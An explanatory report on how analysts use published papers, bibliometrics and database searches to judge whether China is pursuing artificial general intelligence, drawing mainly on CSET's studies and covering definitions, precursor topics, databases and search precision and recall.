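# Using open scientific publications to judge whether a state is pursuing artificial general intelligence

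## Why analysts read published papers to judge a country's AI aims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do most or all of the intellectual tasks people can do, unlike AI built for a single task such as recognising faces. Companies and officials in the United States and China talk of building AGI, and each side wants to know how much research supports the other's talk. One way to find out is to collect and read the scientific papers a country's researchers publish, and check whether they contain the kind of work that building AGI would require. This is a form of open-source intelligence, which is analysis based on publicly available information.

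The fullest published studies of this kind are about China. In July 2023 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *China's Cognitive AI Research*, by William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang, Max Riesenhuber and Daniel Chou. CSET reads the Chinese State Council's 2017 "New Generation AI Development Plan" as announcing an intent to create broadly capable AI, and prominent Chinese scientists had made similar statements. *China's Cognitive AI Research* examined whether the country's research matched these statements. It drew on 850 relevant papers, nearly all from 2018 to 2022, and concluded that China's claims to be working toward AGI "are genuine and must be taken seriously".

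The study belongs to a series that Hannas, formerly the Central Intelligence Agency's senior expert on Chinese open sources, and Chang, a specialist in Chinese science and technology, have written with changing co-authors. *China AI-Brain Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2020) examined Chinese efforts to combine AI with neuroscience. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) drew up a list of Chinese institutions to watch and a prototype "watchboard" for monitoring them. The 2023 study then turned to the papers themselves. Three more studies followed in 2025. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues) covered Chinese doubts about the technology behind chatbots, *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou) covered one city's plans, and *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues) covered AI in robots and other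 physical systems. Because these studies share core authors, agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers would be.

### Who asks, and what papers offer them

Section 1535 of the US defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, enacted in December 2025, creates an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee under the Secretary of Defense. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, an entry in a database of AI laws, the committee must assess where AI is heading, analyze what adversaries are developing, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, an advocacy group's summary, lists adversaries' progress toward AGI among the subjects the committee must assess. An amendment proposed in June 2026 and posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) would add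 a dedicated cell of Pentagon analysts to monitor adversaries' AI continuously.

Interest extends beyond the Pentagon. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, examines how AGI might alter competition between the United States and China. A researcher at the German Council on Foreign Relations co-wrote the study of embodied AI, which makes recommendations to Germany and other American allies as well as to Washington. China also mines foreign scientific literature, using a system that CSET describes as the most comprehensive in the world.

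Analysts could also judge a country's AI aims by intercepting communications, photographing data centres from orbit or interviewing scientists who travel, but papers have some practical advantages. Anyone with the right library subscription can get them, so a second analyst can check the first one's reading. They are dated, so an analyst can compare the research before and after a policy. They list authors and their employers, and often the funder. They are also usually more technically specific than speeches and plans, because an author has to describe a method and its results in enough detail for other specialists to judge them.

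From the first page of a paper, an analyst can learn what problem the researchers are working on, how they approach it, who they are and where they work. For example, Hannas and colleagues include in a list of relevant Chinese research an August 2023 paper in *Science Advances* by Zhang Tielin, Xu Bo and several co-authors. Its title describes a brain-inspired algorithm that uses little computation to reduce "catastrophic forgetting", the tendency of a neural network to lose old skills while learning new ones. Zhang works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, a state institute that Xu directs.

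Analysts also use papers to check whether scientists' research matches their public statements. Xu has said publicly that AI needs more than ever-larger language models, and the paper is evidence that he is researching an alternative. Hannas and colleagues make this comparison for several prominent scientists and treat a match between what they say and what they publish as a sign of sincerity. That seems fair for those scientists, but a match is little evidence of what anyone above them intends.

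A government that misjudges another country's AI aims may be surprised by an effort it dismissed or race against one that doesn't exist. CSET warns of the second mistake in arguing that countries should keep their research visible to one another. It cites the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles.

### The basic terms

Definitions of AGI vary, and a looser definition makes more papers count as AGI research. CNAS uses a common one, which defines AGI as systems that reach human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. Hannas and colleagues, writing on embodied AI, set a stricter standard, requiring the same cognitive abilities as a human. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues had rejected the term and preferred "general AI", by which they meant broadly capable AI that works on its own in new situations, whether or not it resembles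 human intelligence. They objected that the comparison with people brings in emotion, consciousness and morality, which a very capable machine might not need. An analyst looking for humanlike AI could overlook a country that was building another kind. They also thought "general AI" was closer to the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), whose translation is itself in dispute. Because the team's terms have changed from study to study, a reader has to check which definition each study uses before comparing them.

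Analysts use two main methods to study papers. **Bibliometrics** is the statistical study of publications through counts, citations, authors, affiliations and funding. Analysts can use it to find which universities publish most on embodied AI, or whether the number of such papers is rising each quarter. **Full-text review** means judging a paper by reading it rather than relying on its title, keywords or citation data. It is slow, and the results depend on the reader. But a keyword count cannot distinguish a serious attempt at machine reasoning from a paper that mentions reasoning in its abstract because the word is fashionable. CSET chose a largely manual approach in 2023, reasoning that "advanced" AI has no agreed boundary for a search program to apply.

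Analysts also sort papers by the purpose of the research. **Precursor research** is work on an ability or component thought necessary for general AI. No system is generally agreed to be AGI, so nobody can say for certain what it requires. Examples of precursor research include work on causal reasoning and on continual learning, the ability to take on new tasks without forgetting old ones. The paper by Zhang, Xu and their co-authors is about continual learning. A **routine application paper** applies known AI methods to one practical task without aiming at broader ability. CSET found thousands of these, on subjects including self-driving cars, drones, urban surveillance and teaching, and left most of them out.

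### Four claims that sound alike

"The country is pursuing AGI" can mean at least four different things:

1. Some of its scientists work on problems relevant to AGI.
2. Some of its institutions have AGI as their mission.
3. The state funds that work because it wants AGI.
4. The state runs a concentrated program to build AGI.

Each claim asks for more than the one before it, and published papers bear on them very unequally.

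Published papers are nearly conclusive evidence that scientists work on relevant problems. A paper on catastrophic forgetting, for example, is direct evidence of work on that problem, and an analyst who accepts the problem as relevant needs little else. But this is a modest claim, because it would hold for almost any country with a large AI research community, including countries whose governments have never mentioned AGI. To show that China stands out, an analyst would have to run the same search on other countries, and CSET says that comparing China's efforts with those elsewhere was not a goal of its 2023 study.

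An institution's own statements are better evidence of its mission than its papers are. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence has the goal in its name. Hannas and colleagues also cite a national engineering laboratory led by the search company Baidu, which announced in 2017 that it meant to build "a research platform for general AI". Analysts can then use papers to check whether the staff do what the institution declares. If researchers at an institute for general AI published only on licence-plate recognition, an analyst would have good reason to doubt its stated mission.

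Papers help much less with the state's reasons for funding research. A paper may name the agency behind a grant without revealing the agency's purpose, which may differ from the scientist's. In the 2020 study, Jennifer Wang, a computational neuroscientist who appraised the Chinese research for Hannas and colleagues, described how China's more provincial institutes took the extra money that came with a 2016 push for brain-inspired research and continued their existing work. She also found a core of scientists with a real interest in the subject. Papers from both groups could acknowledge the same funder for the same kind of grant.

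The funder's name may not reveal much about a state's aims either. In a survey that accompanied the 2020 study, 92 percent of the specialists in brain-inspired AI reported funding from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, as did 79 percent of researchers working more generally on AI or neuroscience. Only 49 people completed the survey, so the percentages are rough. Still, if most Chinese researchers in these fields get funding from the same foundation, its name on a paper about machine reasoning is weak evidence that Beijing ordered a step toward AGI.

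A concentrated program is the hardest of the four to detect in published papers. It would put money, people and computing power under common direction with AGI as the goal, so the natural places to look for it are budgets, chip purchases, staff movements and data centre construction. Hundreds of papers from scattered universities would not show whether such a program exists. A secret program might even reduce the number of papers, as happened when physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission during the Second World War.

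In retelling, the claim about what scientists are working on easily merges with the claim about state policy, as CSET's own summaries show. The 2023 study describes its subject as work that leads "by design or default" to AGI. "By default" includes researchers who aren't aiming for AGI, so this description stays close to the claim about scientists. The one-page *Summary of “China’s Cognitive AI Research”* presents the papers as validation that China is moving toward broadly capable AI "as a matter of state policy". In a later notice about a *Newsweek* article, CSET describes Chinese scientists "and the government" as focusing on AGI.

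CSET did have grounds for linking the government to the research, chiefly the 2017 plan and official funding categories for research that combines AI with neuroscience. But those are policy documents, and CSET used the papers to test them. The papers can show that the research exists and that capable people are doing it, but they don't supply the missing proof of state intent for a reader who doubts CSET's reading of the plan.

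### CSET's eight steps

CSET set out its method in 2023 so that others could use it on other technologies and other countries. It has eight steps:

1. Write search terms, in Chinese and English, that together map the field.
2. Run the terms through collections of academic journals and across the internet.
3. Have experts assess the content of the papers that come back and keep the relevant ones.
4. Use the metadata of those papers, such as authors, laboratories, funding codes and citations, to build new searches.
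5. Merge the results into one corpus, the set of papers on which the analysis will rest, and carry out entity resolution, which means deciding which different spellings refer to the same person or institution.
6. Have experts assess what the papers contain and how good the research is.
7. Identify the key people and institutions from the content of the papers and the patterns of authorship.
8. Judge the state of the field and where it is heading.

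The second round of searching, in step 4, finds many relevant papers that the first set of search terms typically misses. According to CSET, a search on metadata can double the number found. For example, a search for "continual learning" will miss an author who calls her project "lifelong adaptation," but the second round will find her through a colleague who cited her or shared her grant.

The procedure combines both methods of studying papers. Searching, merging and ranking authors are largely bibliometric, and software could in principle do them. Selecting papers and assessing their quality require somebody who can read Chinese and follow the technical argument, and few people can do both. CSET acknowledges that outsiders can inspect the finished corpus but cannot reproduce the expert opinions used to select its papers, and that the work takes too much labour to sustain without automation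 and a larger sponsor. Two years later, Hannas and colleagues still wrote that a few analysts with the right languages can get a "fractional view" of China's progress from the open literature.

The eight steps do not include a comparison with another country or a deliberate search for evidence against the hypothesis. Step 8 ends with a judgment about a field of research. Inferring a government's aims from that judgment requires a further argument, which the procedure does not provide.

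## Deciding what counts as research on general AI

Before searching for papers, an analyst has to decide which topics count, and that choice largely determines the conclusion. Hannas and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that no one knows for certain how advanced AI will come about, and that the field has no precedents or measures of progress. Any list of precursors therefore depends on a theory, stated or not, of how AGI will arrive.

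Two analysts can read the same papers correctly and still disagree about the size of a country's AGI effort and who leads it, because they expect AGI to come from different kinds of research. Suppose a country's researchers publish 300 papers in a year on brain-inspired computing and robot learning, nearly all from universities. They publish another 100, mostly from companies, on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from huge quantities of text by predicting the next word. An analyst who expects AGI to come from copying the brain and body will find 300 relevant papers and an effort led by universities. A colleague who expects it to come from bigger language models will find 100 papers and an effort led by companies.

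### "General AI" and five ways to reach it

Hannas and colleagues chose the term "general AI" over "AGI" in 2022 because they wanted a target that didn't depend on resemblance to people. The usual tests for AGI, such as the Turing test, use human performance as the standard. Hannas and colleagues instead borrowed three definitions of intelligence from the technical literature, none of which mentions humans: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, and efficient optimization across different domains.

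They also argued from Chinese word order. In 通用人工智能, the word for "general" comes before "artificial intelligence", so the phrase describes AI that is general rather than an artificial version of "general intelligence", a term from human psychology. 人工通用智能, which is closer to the word order of the English "AGI", was far less common in the hundreds of Chinese documents they examined.

An official Chinese text that calls for 通用人工智能 may be calling only for versatile software. According to a CSET translator's note, Chinese writers who use the term usually mean broadly capable AI rather than AI that resembles human cognition. Zilan Qian's 2026 essay *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* accepts that reading for 2017 but doubts that it still holds. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 uses 通用人工智能 alongside a separate term for general-purpose large models, which suggests to Qian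 that the planners now distinguish the two.

Having set aside the human standard, Hannas and colleagues listed five theoretical paths to general AI:

1. Imitate intelligent behaviour with algorithms, taking cues from what people do. They placed mainstream machine learning here and called it the majority view.
2. Reverse-engineer the human brain, on the assumption that a close enough copy of its structure will be intelligent.
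3. Simulate evolution, by running algorithms fast enough to match the work that natural selection did over the whole history of life.
4. Accept non-human forms of intelligence, so that any new kind of machine able to achieve a wide range of goals would qualify.
5. Join brains to computers, so that person and machine together achieve what neither could alone.

The list is more useful for reminding analysts what they might overlook than for sorting papers. Non-human intelligence, for example, is a looser standard for success, not a method that an analyst could search for. The categories also overlap, and specialists disagree about their boundaries. Some don't count whole-brain emulation as AI, while others consider it the main route to AGI. In practice, Hannas and colleagues surveyed three areas of Chinese work: mainstream computing, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces. They acknowledged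 that they might have missed something transformative in a provincial laboratory.

By 2023 the range had narrowed again. CSET assumed that AGI would be reached by modelling human cognition. It moved many of the papers on brain-computer interfaces to a separate study, having found more than 4,000 by Chinese authors, only a few of them specifically about AGI. It also dropped pure neuroscience. But it kept machine-learning papers on cognitive abilities even where the researchers had taken nothing from biology, reasoning that such work was brain-inspired in effect. This let in a great deal of ordinary machine learning, and a stricter analyst could reasonably have left these papers out.

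### The twelve categories of the 2023 study

CSET looked for "bottlenecks", abilities that people have and machine learning lacked, and sorted them into twelve categories. The 24 papers that Hannas and colleagues singled out in January 2025 include examples for most of these categories. Hannas and colleagues did not sort the papers this way, so the pairings here are based on the papers' titles.

- Sensemaking: reasoning, causation, common sense and the handling of uncertainty. An example is a 2023 paper by Tang Xiaojuan and co-authors, which argues that language models reason from the meaning of words rather than by manipulating symbols.
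- Pattern recognition learning: learning from few examples, transferring skills and learning continuously. Zhang Chi and co-authors published a 2024 paper on learning concepts from a few examples at a human level. The paper on catastrophic forgetting by Zhang Tielin and Xu Bo also belongs here.
- Awareness: self-consciousness, empathy, moral reasoning and "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others are thinking. Zhao Zhuoya and Zeng Yi used a brain-inspired theory-of-mind network in 2023 to improve cooperation and competition among artificial agents.
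- Brain-inspired AI: work that goes beyond perception to cognition as a whole. Shen Guobin and Zeng Yi's 2023 paper evolves brain-like circuits for spiking neural networks, which imitate the pulses of nerve cells.
- Embodiment: robotics and navigation as a way of learning from surroundings. Huang Jiangyong and co-authors presented a "generalist agent" for three-dimensional worlds in 2024.
- Perception: vision, attention and awareness of a situation. Ni Bolin and co-authors adapted models that link images to language so that they could recognise general video (2022).
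- Hardware: chips with artificial neurons, or chips that process data where they store it. The nearest example is a light-based chip that Xu Zhihao and co-authors described in *Science* in 2024 and expressly linked to AGI.
- Generative AI: language models and image generators. Zou Xu, Yang Zhilin and Tang Jie worked in 2021 on controlling what a language model writes.
- Memory: recall of episodes and associations, as distinct from computer storage.
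- Reinforcement learning and imagination: planning, creativity, games and learning from rewards.
- Affective computing: artificial emotion, and reading feelings from faces, body language or text.
- Applications with a human in the loop: brain-computer interfaces and other ways of extending human thought.

CSET also collected papers that discuss AGI as a goal without tackling any particular bottleneck.

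The 2023 categories include emotion, empathy, consciousness and moral reasoning, although the team had objected a year earlier that such things distract from what a general AI needs. Because the categories describe a humanlike mind, they suit a search for researchers who want to build one, but they would be less useful for finding a powerful system that worked differently.

The bigger gap is in language models, which CSET included under generative AI but said were "not a specific focus of this study". No category covers the training of very large models, and the hardware category covers brain-like chips rather than the clusters of ordinary processors on which companies train language models. This is partly because nearly all the papers date from 2018 to 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. CSET conceded that modelling human cognition "may not even be the quickest or most likely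 approach". The corpus can therefore support a claim that Chinese scientists work on many parts of human cognition, but it is a poor guide to how much China was doing on language models, the approach that the leading American companies had chosen.

### What Chinese scientists say against language models

In January 2025 Hannas and colleagues examined what Chinese scientists thought was wrong with language models as a route to general AI. They found strong doubts among leading scientists. Zhu Songchun, director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, compared China's achievements with language models to climbing Everest when the goal is the moon. In his view the models have no cognitive architecture and cannot reason about causes or mathematics. Zheng Qinghua, president of Tongji University, complained that they use too much data and computing power, lose old skills,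 reason weakly and can't detect their own errors.

Other scientists wanted to keep language models and add to them. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who founded the language-model company Zhipu, thought enlarging the models still had a long way to go, but that size alone would not guarantee general AI. He wanted models to be "embodied in the world". Hannas and colleagues found similar views in government. A Beijing city plan of May 2023 supported large models and, in a separate item, called for "new paths" to general AI, including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence.

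An analyst of China who searched only for papers on language models would miss work that prominent people there regard as important. It is harder to say how widely Chinese researchers share the doubts about language models, because the study gathered criticism from well-known scientists and didn't survey the field. Some of these critics were also promoting their own alternatives. Zhu, for example, founded his institute on the premise that language models are a dead end.

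Hannas and colleagues then checked whether the doubts showed up in research. They searched for papers since 2021 on both general AI and language models, found 78, rejected 15 as off topic and highlighted 24 as addressing the models' weaknesses. These papers are weaker evidence than the public statements. One is about the opportunities ChatGPT creates for economics. Several others deal with more efficient ways to fine-tune a language model or adapt it to a specialist field, and a researcher who believed language models would lead to AGI might write the same papers to fix the models' faults.

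Hannas, a member of the team, told The Washington Times (2025) that adding parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, won't by itself produce human-equivalent AI, which will have to be embodied "sooner or later". He may be right, but an analyst who holds this view will tend to judge a country that invests in robots as closer to general AI than other analysts would.

Language models have also advanced since January 2025, when the team judged that they had no explicit mechanism for reasoning. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes an experiment in which 16 artificial "researchers", all running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, work as a team to propose and test new designs for language models. A list of precursors drawn up today would almost certainly have to include such systems, whether or not they reason as people do.

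### Whether to count embodied AI

Embodied AI learns by acting through a robotic or simulated body. In December 2025, Hannas and colleagues argued for counting work on it as research on general AI. They reasoned that a language model learns words only through other words, whereas a robot can test what it has learned against real objects, so it should be less prone to making things up. They also argued that robots can learn social and emotional skills from the people around them, collect endless new data from their surroundings, and share what they learn over a network.

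Chinese scientists themselves connect embodied AI to AGI. Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua professor who pioneered the field in China, has written that embodiment will push AI toward AGI. In a review of the field, Wang Yequan and Sun Aixin report that embodied AI is widely believed to be either an essential path to AGI or part of its definition. A Chinese guide to grading embodied systems, issued in October 2024, makes AGI its highest grade. An analyst who excluded embodied AI from research on AGI would be ignoring the researchers' stated purpose.

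The objection to counting embodied AI as AGI research is that most of the money and effort may have another purpose. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Chinese provinces are investing in AI that learns from workers on factory floors because they want to address an ageing population and a sluggish economy. It says embodied AI could "in theory" bring a lead in the race to AGI. Chang, Arcesati and Junusova (2026), in *Embodied AI*, a report for the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), treat the robotics drive chiefly as industrial policy. MERICS says the benefits Chinese policymakers see in it include economic growth, military power and "possibly" AGI. Hannas and colleagues themselves concede that embodiment won't lead to AGI automatically, and that it is hard to tell how much of the research will simply produce better robots.

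Their definition is also very broad. In 2025 they counted drones, self-driving cars and household appliances as bodies for embodied AI. In 2023 CSET had left out most papers on self-driving cars and drones because it considered them routine applications. The same drone paper could therefore be treated as irrelevant in the 2023 study and as a step toward AGI in the 2025 one.

Hannas and colleagues report that developers in Wuhan expect AGI to emerge from AI systems used across the whole range of human activity, with each use improving the system. On that theory, every application is precursor research, and sorting papers by whether they contribute to AGI would be pointless. A workable compromise is to count a robotics paper if it tests whether a skill carries over to unfamiliar objects, places or machines, and to leave out papers on making one machine better at one job.

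### Work toward AGI under another name

A list of the right topics can still miss papers because of their vocabulary. Qian argues that Chinese laboratories are building what American researchers would call precursors to AGI without describing them that way. The dominant theory in the leading American laboratories is that AGI will come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Many Chinese scientists picture a slower process in which a model perceives the world, predicts what an action will do, acts through a body and learns from the result. People who think of AGI this way have little reason to apply the term to automated programming, even if they do a lot of work on it.

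Both of Qian's examples rest on the laboratories' claims about themselves. In September 2025, the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, presented work that records how AI agents use tools and feeds the recordings back into training. It also claimed that its AI had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, a company that its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, claimed in February 2026 that AI was generating 80 percent of its newly committed code. According to Qian, neither mentioned recursive self-improvement, in English or Chinese. The institute wrote instead about "agentic capability" and the state's targets for adopting AI.

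The institute's paper on the network designs complicates her point. In *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which one AI module proposes a design and writes the code, another trains and tests it, and a third analyses the result to guide the next proposal. They report that over 1,773 experiments the system produced 106 designs that beat the best existing ones of their type. They call this the first demonstration of "Artificial Superintelligence for AI research" and a blueprint for "self-accelerating AI systems". The press used similar language. China Daily's *Shanghai Innovation Institute marks first anniversary with AI innovations* (2025) mentions an "AI superintelligence research system", and Yi (2025), reporting in Chinese, uses the equivalent term, 超智能.

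Qian's argument fits another of the institute's papers better. *LIMI* (2025), written with several universities, is about training AI agents for software development and scientific research from a small number of carefully chosen examples. Its abstract uses the terms "agentic intelligence" and "machine autonomy" but doesn't mention AGI. Searching titles and abstracts for "AGI" would miss both this paper and the one on network designs, and adding "superintelligence" would catch only the one on network designs.

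Analysts should be as wary of grand language as of modest language. All 106 designs that Liu and colleagues report are for linear attention, which uses less computation to relate the parts of a long text to one another in a language model. The score that guided the search gave equal weight to the improvement in training error, the improvement on benchmark tests, and a quality rating from another language model. The system did not apply the new designs to the AI doing the research, so it improved other models but not itself. The experiments took 20,000 hours of processor time, equivalent to running more than 400 processors continuously for two days, which is a small cluster by the standards of a leading AI company.

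The later paper *ASI-Evolve* (2026) applies a similar approach to training data and training algorithms as well as network design. Its best design beat a standard baseline by about one point, a small but real gain that was nearly three times the margin of the best human design in the comparison. The Shanghai Innovation Institute also announced in February 2026 that a system called FARS had produced 100 research papers in ten days, but that count does not show whether any of the papers were good.

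In *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Brian Tse of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI takes a different view from Qian, saying that the Chinese AI community is less concerned with self-improvement and more with useful applications. Both views can be true, because automating programming is useful to a company whatever it believes about AGI. Some Chinese laboratories use the term AGI freely. In January 2026 Tsinghua and Zhipu hosted a summit called AGI-Next, where leading figures from Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent also spoke, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Such laboratories tend to mean something practical by AGI, which Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes as "smart enough to do human work".

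### A list for 2026

The sample list below draws on several theories of AGI and defines each topic by the work researchers did rather than the label they gave it.

| Precursor | What a paper must show to count | Narrow work it could be confused with |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | AI proposes, runs and evaluates experiments on AI methods, and the result holds up on larger models | Automatic tuning of settings, or a search through a fixed menu of designs |
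| Training at scale | How a general-purpose model's abilities change with size, data or computing power, or a method that makes very large training runs possible | Fine-tuning an existing model for one industry |
| Agents for long tasks | AI plans and completes tasks with many steps, including kinds it did not train on | A customer-service bot that follows a fixed script |
| Continual learning | A system learns several different tasks in turn and keeps the earlier skills | Retraining a model on new data for the same task |
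| Causal and abstract reasoning | A system solves problems of a kind absent from its training | A high score on one familiar test, or a statistical study of causes in medical records |
| Embodied learning | A skill learned in one setting works with new objects, places or bodies | A robot arm or drone tuned for one job |

By these criteria, the paper by Liu and colleagues counts as automated AI research. Their system wrote its own designs in code instead of choosing from a preset list, and they tested the best ones on larger models. *LIMI* would count under agents only if its tests included kinds of task missing from the training examples. MiniMax's 80 percent figure doesn't belong in the corpus, because it is a company's statement about itself, with no method or data to examine. An analyst can still note it as a lead.

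The table has its own bias. It omits emotion and consciousness, and includes brain-inspired work only if that work produces one of the six abilities. Someone who shares Zeng Yi's belief that AI must mirror the structure of the brain would object, and could add a row. It matters more that analysts fix the list before searching, so that the results don't shape it, and record which row each paper matched. A reader who doubts that robots lead to AGI can then remove the papers on embodied AI and check whether the conclusion still holds.

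## Finding the papers

An analyst with a fixed list of precursors still has to decide which databases to search and how to search them. Those decisions can change even a basic result. In *Identifying AI Research*, Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023) tried four ways of picking out AI papers from the same collection of 72 million publications. Depending on the method, the share of AI papers with an author at a Chinese institution ranged from 35 to 44 percent.

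### What each database covers

Web of Science, Clarivate's commercial index, covers selected journals and conferences and records which papers cite which. It and its rival Scopus were the main sources for bibliometrics for decades. *Evaluating the linguistic coverage of OpenAlex* (Céspedes et al., 2025) describes both as largely biased toward English. OpenAlex, a free index launched in 2022, covers more journals and languages. But its Chinese records are incomplete and discontinuous, so an apparent jump in Chinese output may only be a change in the database.

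The main source for papers in Chinese is China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a large commercial database of Chinese academic literature. CiteSpace (2025), the website of a program for mapping scientific literature, gives a rough idea of how much more CNKI can hold than other databases. On 25 December 2025, the developer searched several databases for the program's name. Web of Science returned 7,930 articles, Scopus 10,843 and CNKI 23,986. The CNKI figure includes theses, so the counts are not strictly comparable, and the gap would be different for another subject.

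AI researchers also publish outside journals. Many post preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed, on the free site arXiv. In computer science, leading conferences matter as much as good journals, and *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) draws on 106,622 papers from just 13 of them. Papers on arXiv and at these conferences are almost entirely in English. Schoeberl and colleagues found that about 25 percent of papers from top AI conferences had an author at a Chinese institution, compared with only 9 percent of arXiv papers. The arXiv figure is too low, since the author's country was unknown for 35 percent of papers there, and the site also covers physics and mathematics.

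| Source | Coverage | Language | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | Selected journals and conferences | Mostly English | No, only links to publishers |
| Dimensions | Broad commercial index that links papers to grants and patents | Mostly English | Mostly links to publishers |
| OpenAlex | Very broad free index | Many, with gaps in Chinese | Links to free copies where they exist |
| arXiv | Preprints in computer science, mathematics and physics | 99 percent English | Yes, free |
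| CNKI | Chinese journals, theses and conference papers | Mostly Chinese | Yes, by subscription |
| Conference proceedings | Papers that passed review at one conference | Mostly English | Usually free |

CSET's 2023 study of 850 papers used a merged collection of six sources: Dimensions, Web of Science, Microsoft Academic Graph, CNKI, arXiv and Papers With Code, a site that linked papers to their software. Only arXiv is still in the collection. Microsoft Academic Graph shut down in 2021. By December 2024, when *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) listed the sources again, Dimensions and CNKI were gone too. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which builds public tools from the collection, removed Web of Science in 2025. According to ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, this removed about 7 percent of the publications, spread fairly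 evenly across regions and fields. ETO's *Documentation* for its research clusters now lists arXiv and three broad indexes: OpenAlex, The Lens and Semantic Scholar.

An analyst with a subscription can still search Web of Science, Dimensions and CNKI directly. But the merged collection no longer includes CNKI, so nobody could repeat the 2023 study with CSET's current tools alone. In 2023, 21 percent of the publications that Schoeberl and colleagues examined had a title or abstract in Chinese. ETO now reports that the collection contains relatively few such publications, because Chinese policies have made the data hard to obtain. According to ETO's *Documentation* for its Map of Science, an online tool for exploring research, the map leaves out papers available only in China-based journals.

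An analyst of China has to search CNKI separately, usually through a university library, and foreign access has become harder. Even in 2023, the library subscription that CSET used covered journals but not the full text of theses and dissertations. Judging by the titles, CSET thought a larger share of the theses than of the journal articles might be relevant.

### Measuring a search

**Precision** is the share of retrieved papers that are relevant. **Recall** is the share of relevant papers that the search retrieved. Improving one usually worsens the other.

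In an invented example, a database holds 10,000 Chinese papers, of which 200 are about continual learning in AI. A search for 持续学习, "continual learning", returns 150 papers, and 120 of them are relevant. Precision is 80 percent (120 of 150), and recall is 60 percent (120 of 200). The analyst then adds 终身学习, "lifelong learning", which some AI researchers prefer but which is also the ordinary Chinese term for adult education. The wider search returns 500 papers, of which 170 are relevant, so recall rises to 85 percent and precision drops to 34 percent.

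If somebody is going to read the results, a wider search is better, because a reader can discard an irrelevant paper, such as one on evening classes, in seconds but can't assess a paper the search missed. An analyst who only counts papers needs high precision as well as wide coverage, or she will count irrelevant papers as AI research.

### Keywords, classifiers and citation clusters

A keyword search is the easiest method to set up, but its results depend heavily on the keywords chosen. Liu, Shapira and Yue (2021), in *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research*, used four published definitions of AI to search Web of Science for articles from 2010 to May 2020. Searching only for "artificial intelligence" returned 13,310 articles. The broadest definition, from the World Intellectual Property Organization, returned 532,314, or 40 times as many. It included general statistical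 terms such as "logistic regression", which medical researchers often use. Three such terms accounted for 195,477 articles, only about 2 percent of which were in the database's own AI category.

Liu and colleagues had a systematic way to choose words. They began with ten core terms, such as "machine learning" and "neural net", and calculated a "hit ratio" for each further candidate:

hit ratio = articles found by both the candidate and the core terms ÷ all articles found by the candidate

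They accepted candidate terms with a ratio of at least 70 percent and rejected those at 30 percent or below. For each of the rest, they read 25 abstracts that matched the candidate but none of the core terms, and generally kept the candidate if more than half were about AI. They rejected "adaptive learning" because only 12 of its 25 abstracts were about AI. The abbreviation "AI" had a ratio of only about 17 percent, partly because it also stands for artificial insemination.

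The procedure works well for mainstream AI but badly for research on general AI. "Commonsense reasoning", "cognitive robotics" and "affective computing" all had ratios below 30 percent, so Liu and colleagues rejected them without reading any abstracts. A low ratio can mean that a term has little to do with AI, or that the researchers using it work outside the mainstream. An analyst looking for unusual routes to AGI needs to find those researchers, so she would do better to read a sample of abstracts for every candidate term, whatever its ratio.

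A classifier is a program that learns to recognise relevant papers from examples that people have labelled. Schoeberl and colleagues trained theirs on arXiv, where authors choose a subject category and volunteer editors check it. They treated six categories, including robotics and computer vision, as AI. Their citation method starts from clusters of papers that cite one another more than they cite papers outside the cluster. If most papers in a cluster appear to be about AI, the method counts them all as AI. They compared these methods with a search of titles and abstracts for 104 English and 35 Chinese keywords.

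| Method | Precision on arXiv papers | Recall on arXiv papers | Recall on papers from top AI conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Citation clusters | 89% | 72% | 76% |
| Classifier | 89% | 87% | 81% |

The remaining method, which assigns papers to subject fields by comparing their text with Wikipedia articles, did about as poorly as keywords. The keywords missed half the papers from the field's leading conferences. They also dated quickly. CSET compiled them in 2019 and 2020, and they include neither "language model" nor "transformer", the network design behind today's chatbots.

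The classifier's lead is partly due to its training examples, which came from arXiv and included many of the conference papers. It also works only in English. Schoeberl and colleagues recommend using it for English papers and keywords for Chinese ones, with careful manual review. But this measures a country's English and Chinese output by different methods, so an analyst shouldn't read much into a difference between the two.

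The classifier recognises AI in general, which is a more basic problem for judging a state's interest in AGI. arXiv has no category for precursors of AGI, so an analyst would need her own labelled examples, and paying experts to label them is expensive. Language models can now do much of the labelling. In *AI on AI*, Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024) trained a classifier on labels from OpenAI's GPT. It reached 82 percent accuracy, nine points higher than the arXiv-trained classifier.

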